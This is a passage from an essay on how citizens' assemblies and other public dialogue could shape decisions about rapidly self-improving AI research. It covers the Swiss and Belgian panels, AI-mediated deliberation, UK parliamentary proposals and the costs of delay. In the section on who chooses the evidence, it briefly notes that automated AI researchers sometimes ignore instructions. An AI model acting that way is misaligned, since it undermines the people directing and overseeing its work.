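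But negotiators settled the EU's main AI law before the panel finished. A press release from the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU, *Citizens’ panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*, acknowledges some distance between the citizens' concerns and the law's contents. A panel on automating research could likewise come too late if companies had already done it.

No citizens' assembly appears to have taken up self-accelerating AI. The Swiss and Belgian groups discussed work, education, privacy, false information and the power of AI companies, but neither made proposals about AI systems that improve their successors. An assembly on that subject would need more specific questions, such as what companies must tell the public about automated research, who may order them to stop, and how strong the evidence for such an order should be.

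The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls for a standing assembly on AI in the United Kingdom. During an acceleration, a standing assembly could meet within days instead of spending months on recruitment, and its members would already know the subject. But long-serving members may become less like the people they are supposed to represent, so the assembly would have to replace some of them regularly.

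### Views after deliberation

Deliberation can change people's opinions, which is one reason not to treat a poll as the public's final answer. In the survey before the Swiss assembly, 37 per cent of respondents felt positive about AI's effect on society and 31 per cent felt negative. About 63 per cent were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The 39 participants who completed another questionnaire after the four-day assembly reported, on average, a more favourable view of AI than before.

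The change was statistically significant, but it is weak evidence about what the whole public would think. The group was small, participants reported the change themselves, and there was no comparison group that read about AI at home. People may also have warmed to AI because they enjoyed the weekends or liked the experts.

The participants still proposed limits on AI despite their more favourable view of it. Similarly, respondents to the Future of Life Institute's poll who knew more about AI tended to see more of both its benefits and its dangers, and wanted tighter safeguards. So better-informed people might reject a blanket ban on AI but support strict rules for the most advanced research. To test this, researchers would have to ask assembly members and a comparison group the same questions before and after the sessions.

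### AI as a mediator

AI might make deliberation faster and open it to more people. In 2024, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published a study in *Science* called *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Participants wrote down their opinions on a social or political question. An AI system used these opinions to draft a statement that the group might agree on, then revised it after they criticised it. Across experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Their views also tended to move closer together. The team found similar results in an online assembly that reflected the British population.

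The experiment is now at least two AI generations old, but a newer model would not remove its main limitation. People can agree on a statement more easily than on a decision, because a skilful draft can leave out whatever divides them. A group might unanimously endorse "AI research should be safe and benefit everyone" and still disagree completely about whether to pause that research.

Later projects have tested technology in local decision-making. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes a trial on adult social care in the London borough of Camden. More than 1,200 residents said what mattered most to them, and a randomly selected group of 41 then discussed the subject in three online sessions. The organisers found that people needed to see one another at the start to build relationships, and several participants disliked the audio-only discussions. Almost any number of people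 can answer a question online, but the trial still relied on a small group for the detailed discussion.

Participants at a workshop described in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* similarly suggested that AI may help assemblies more by improving how people deliberate than by increasing the number who take part. They also suggested that it helps less when people want opposite things. One safeguard they discussed is to let each person check an AI summary of her views before anyone else uses it.

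Organisers would need to be especially careful if the subject were AI itself. A company with an interest in rapid progress shouldn't supply the only system that summarises objections to that progress. People could still use AI to translate documents or find evidence, but participants should be able to read the original contributions and correct the summaries.

### Public debate in 2026

AI became a prominent political issue in 2026. Legislators in the United States and Australia held hearings, and the UN Security Council received a briefing. The Los Angeles Times reported that disputes over data centres featured in major races before the American midterm elections. Rose also mentions protests, students booing at graduation ceremonies and warnings from the Pope.

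Hearings put evidence on the record, and anyone can follow them. But the committee chooses the witnesses, who are often company executives, officials and academics. Members of the public usually only listen. A Security Council briefing is further removed from ordinary people, since only governments have seats. These events can help prepare for a public dialogue but can't replace it.

The British parliament came closer to a decision. Its Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both houses and several parties, took evidence and published its report on 14 September. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026), the committee found existing law unfit for purpose and called for a comprehensive AI bill and a new oversight body. It recommended prohibitions extending to the development of very powerful AI, including superintelligence,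 and suggested a public consultation on exactly what to prohibit. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* mentions that a member of parliament also introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, the latest in a series of such bills from individual members.

A consultation like that would give people something definite to influence. It would probably attract mostly companies, campaigners and lawyers, though, because most people don't write to government departments about draft rules. Combining it with an assembly would bring in people who wouldn't respond on their own.

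The European Commission did use random selection that autumn for a panel on democratic resilience. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that about 150 people from all 27 member states met three times and made 23 recommendations. AI was only one of many topics. The Commission promised the recommendations would "inform" its work, which does not oblige it to act on any of them.

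### Whether lay people can judge

Most people can't work out whether the returns to AI research are high enough for progress to accelerate, and voting on the question wouldn't help. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, therefore distinguishes between the tasks an assembly might be given. Diagnosing a technical incident is a poor task for an assembly because it requires speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes information that is dangerous to share. Assemblies are much better at deciding what risks a society should accept. They can also set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and judge afterwards whether the officials respected them.

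This division would work for the warning signs discussed earlier. Experts could estimate, for example, that an indicator would cause two mistaken pauses for every justified one. Whether that ratio is acceptable is a value judgment, and an assembly could make it before anyone has to use the indicator.

Facts and values are not always easy to separate. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disagreements about whether AI will transform society rest largely on assumptions about history and technological change, such as how far ahead anyone can predict technology and whether a rapid trend will continue. They want a broader range of people to count as experts. Their argument supports inviting historians and social scientists to give evidence more than it supports letting an assembly make the forecast. It also implies that an assembly that hears only from AI researchers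 may mistake the researchers' assumptions for facts.

### Rivals and the risk of a race

A dialogue in one country doesn't bind any other. Cascio, despite his faith in openness, wrote in 2004 that no nation would risk falling behind its competitors, regardless of treaties or UN resolutions. If American citizens chose to slow down, less careful competitors elsewhere could still catch up.

That is a good argument against slowing down unilaterally, but participants in a dialogue don't have to recommend that. They could recommend a limit that applies only if other countries accept it and inspectors can check compliance. Such a recommendation would help a government negotiate, because a foreign rival has more reason to trust a promise that voters are likely to uphold. Many of the questions are also domestic. For example, a country can decide on its own who may stop a dangerous experiment in its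 laboratories.

Public discussion, like published analysis, might make a race worse. Fisher and Severini point out that believing AI will transform society creates pressure to develop it first. But companies already advertise their ambitions, and 49 per cent of Americans in the Future of Life Institute's poll expected superhuman AI within five years, so avoiding public discussion is unlikely to prevent a race now. Organisers can limit the harm by inviting sceptics as well as believers.

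### Who chooses the evidence

AI companies could steer a public dialogue without lying. They know more about their own systems than anyone else does, can pay for events and can decide which facts to release. An assembly might hear at length about future medicines but learn nothing about how often automated researchers ignore instructions. Frazier's council would face this danger too, because industry experts would help compile its training materials.

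Other organisers have preferences too. The Swiss centre that ran the assembly works on AI, helped to pay for the event and provided a main speaker. Participants rated its neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, which is reassuring, but people can't easily notice evidence they weren't shown. Campaigners who favour a ban could make the opposite mistake by inviting mostly people who fear extinction.

An independent organiser could let supporters and critics of rapid progress each choose some of the witnesses, and could publish everything the participants see. It could also run two assemblies with the same questions but different experts. If both reached similar conclusions, the choice of experts probably didn't determine the result. If they disagreed sharply, politicians would know not to rely on either. Participants would still need to see evidence from inside the companies, or an auditor's summary of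 it.

### Lives lost to delay

If faster AI research would lead to new treatments, delaying it could cause deaths. Chan and colleagues include the harms of delayed progress among the things policymakers should weigh. A public dialogue delays research if companies have to wait for the result, as they would under the Statement on Superintelligence. Otherwise, an assembly can meet while research continues.

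Whether waiting does more good than harm depends on how much it reduces the risk of disaster. Suppose, with invented figures, that a year's delay would lead to 100,000 deaths but make a disaster that kills a billion people less likely. Lowering the chance of that disaster by a tenth of a percentage point would save a million lives on average, but lowering it by only a thousandth of a percentage point would save 10,000, and the delay would do more harm than good. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and discussion alone may not reduce the risk at all.

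That uncertainty is a reason to begin the dialogue early, while nobody has to stop work to wait for it. It is also a reason to include people with serious illnesses, who have the most to lose from a delay and may have different views about how much risk is acceptable. In the CBS poll, people were hopeful about medical discoveries even though most wanted AI to slow down. An assembly that included these patients could ask its members which kinds of research should continue during a pause.
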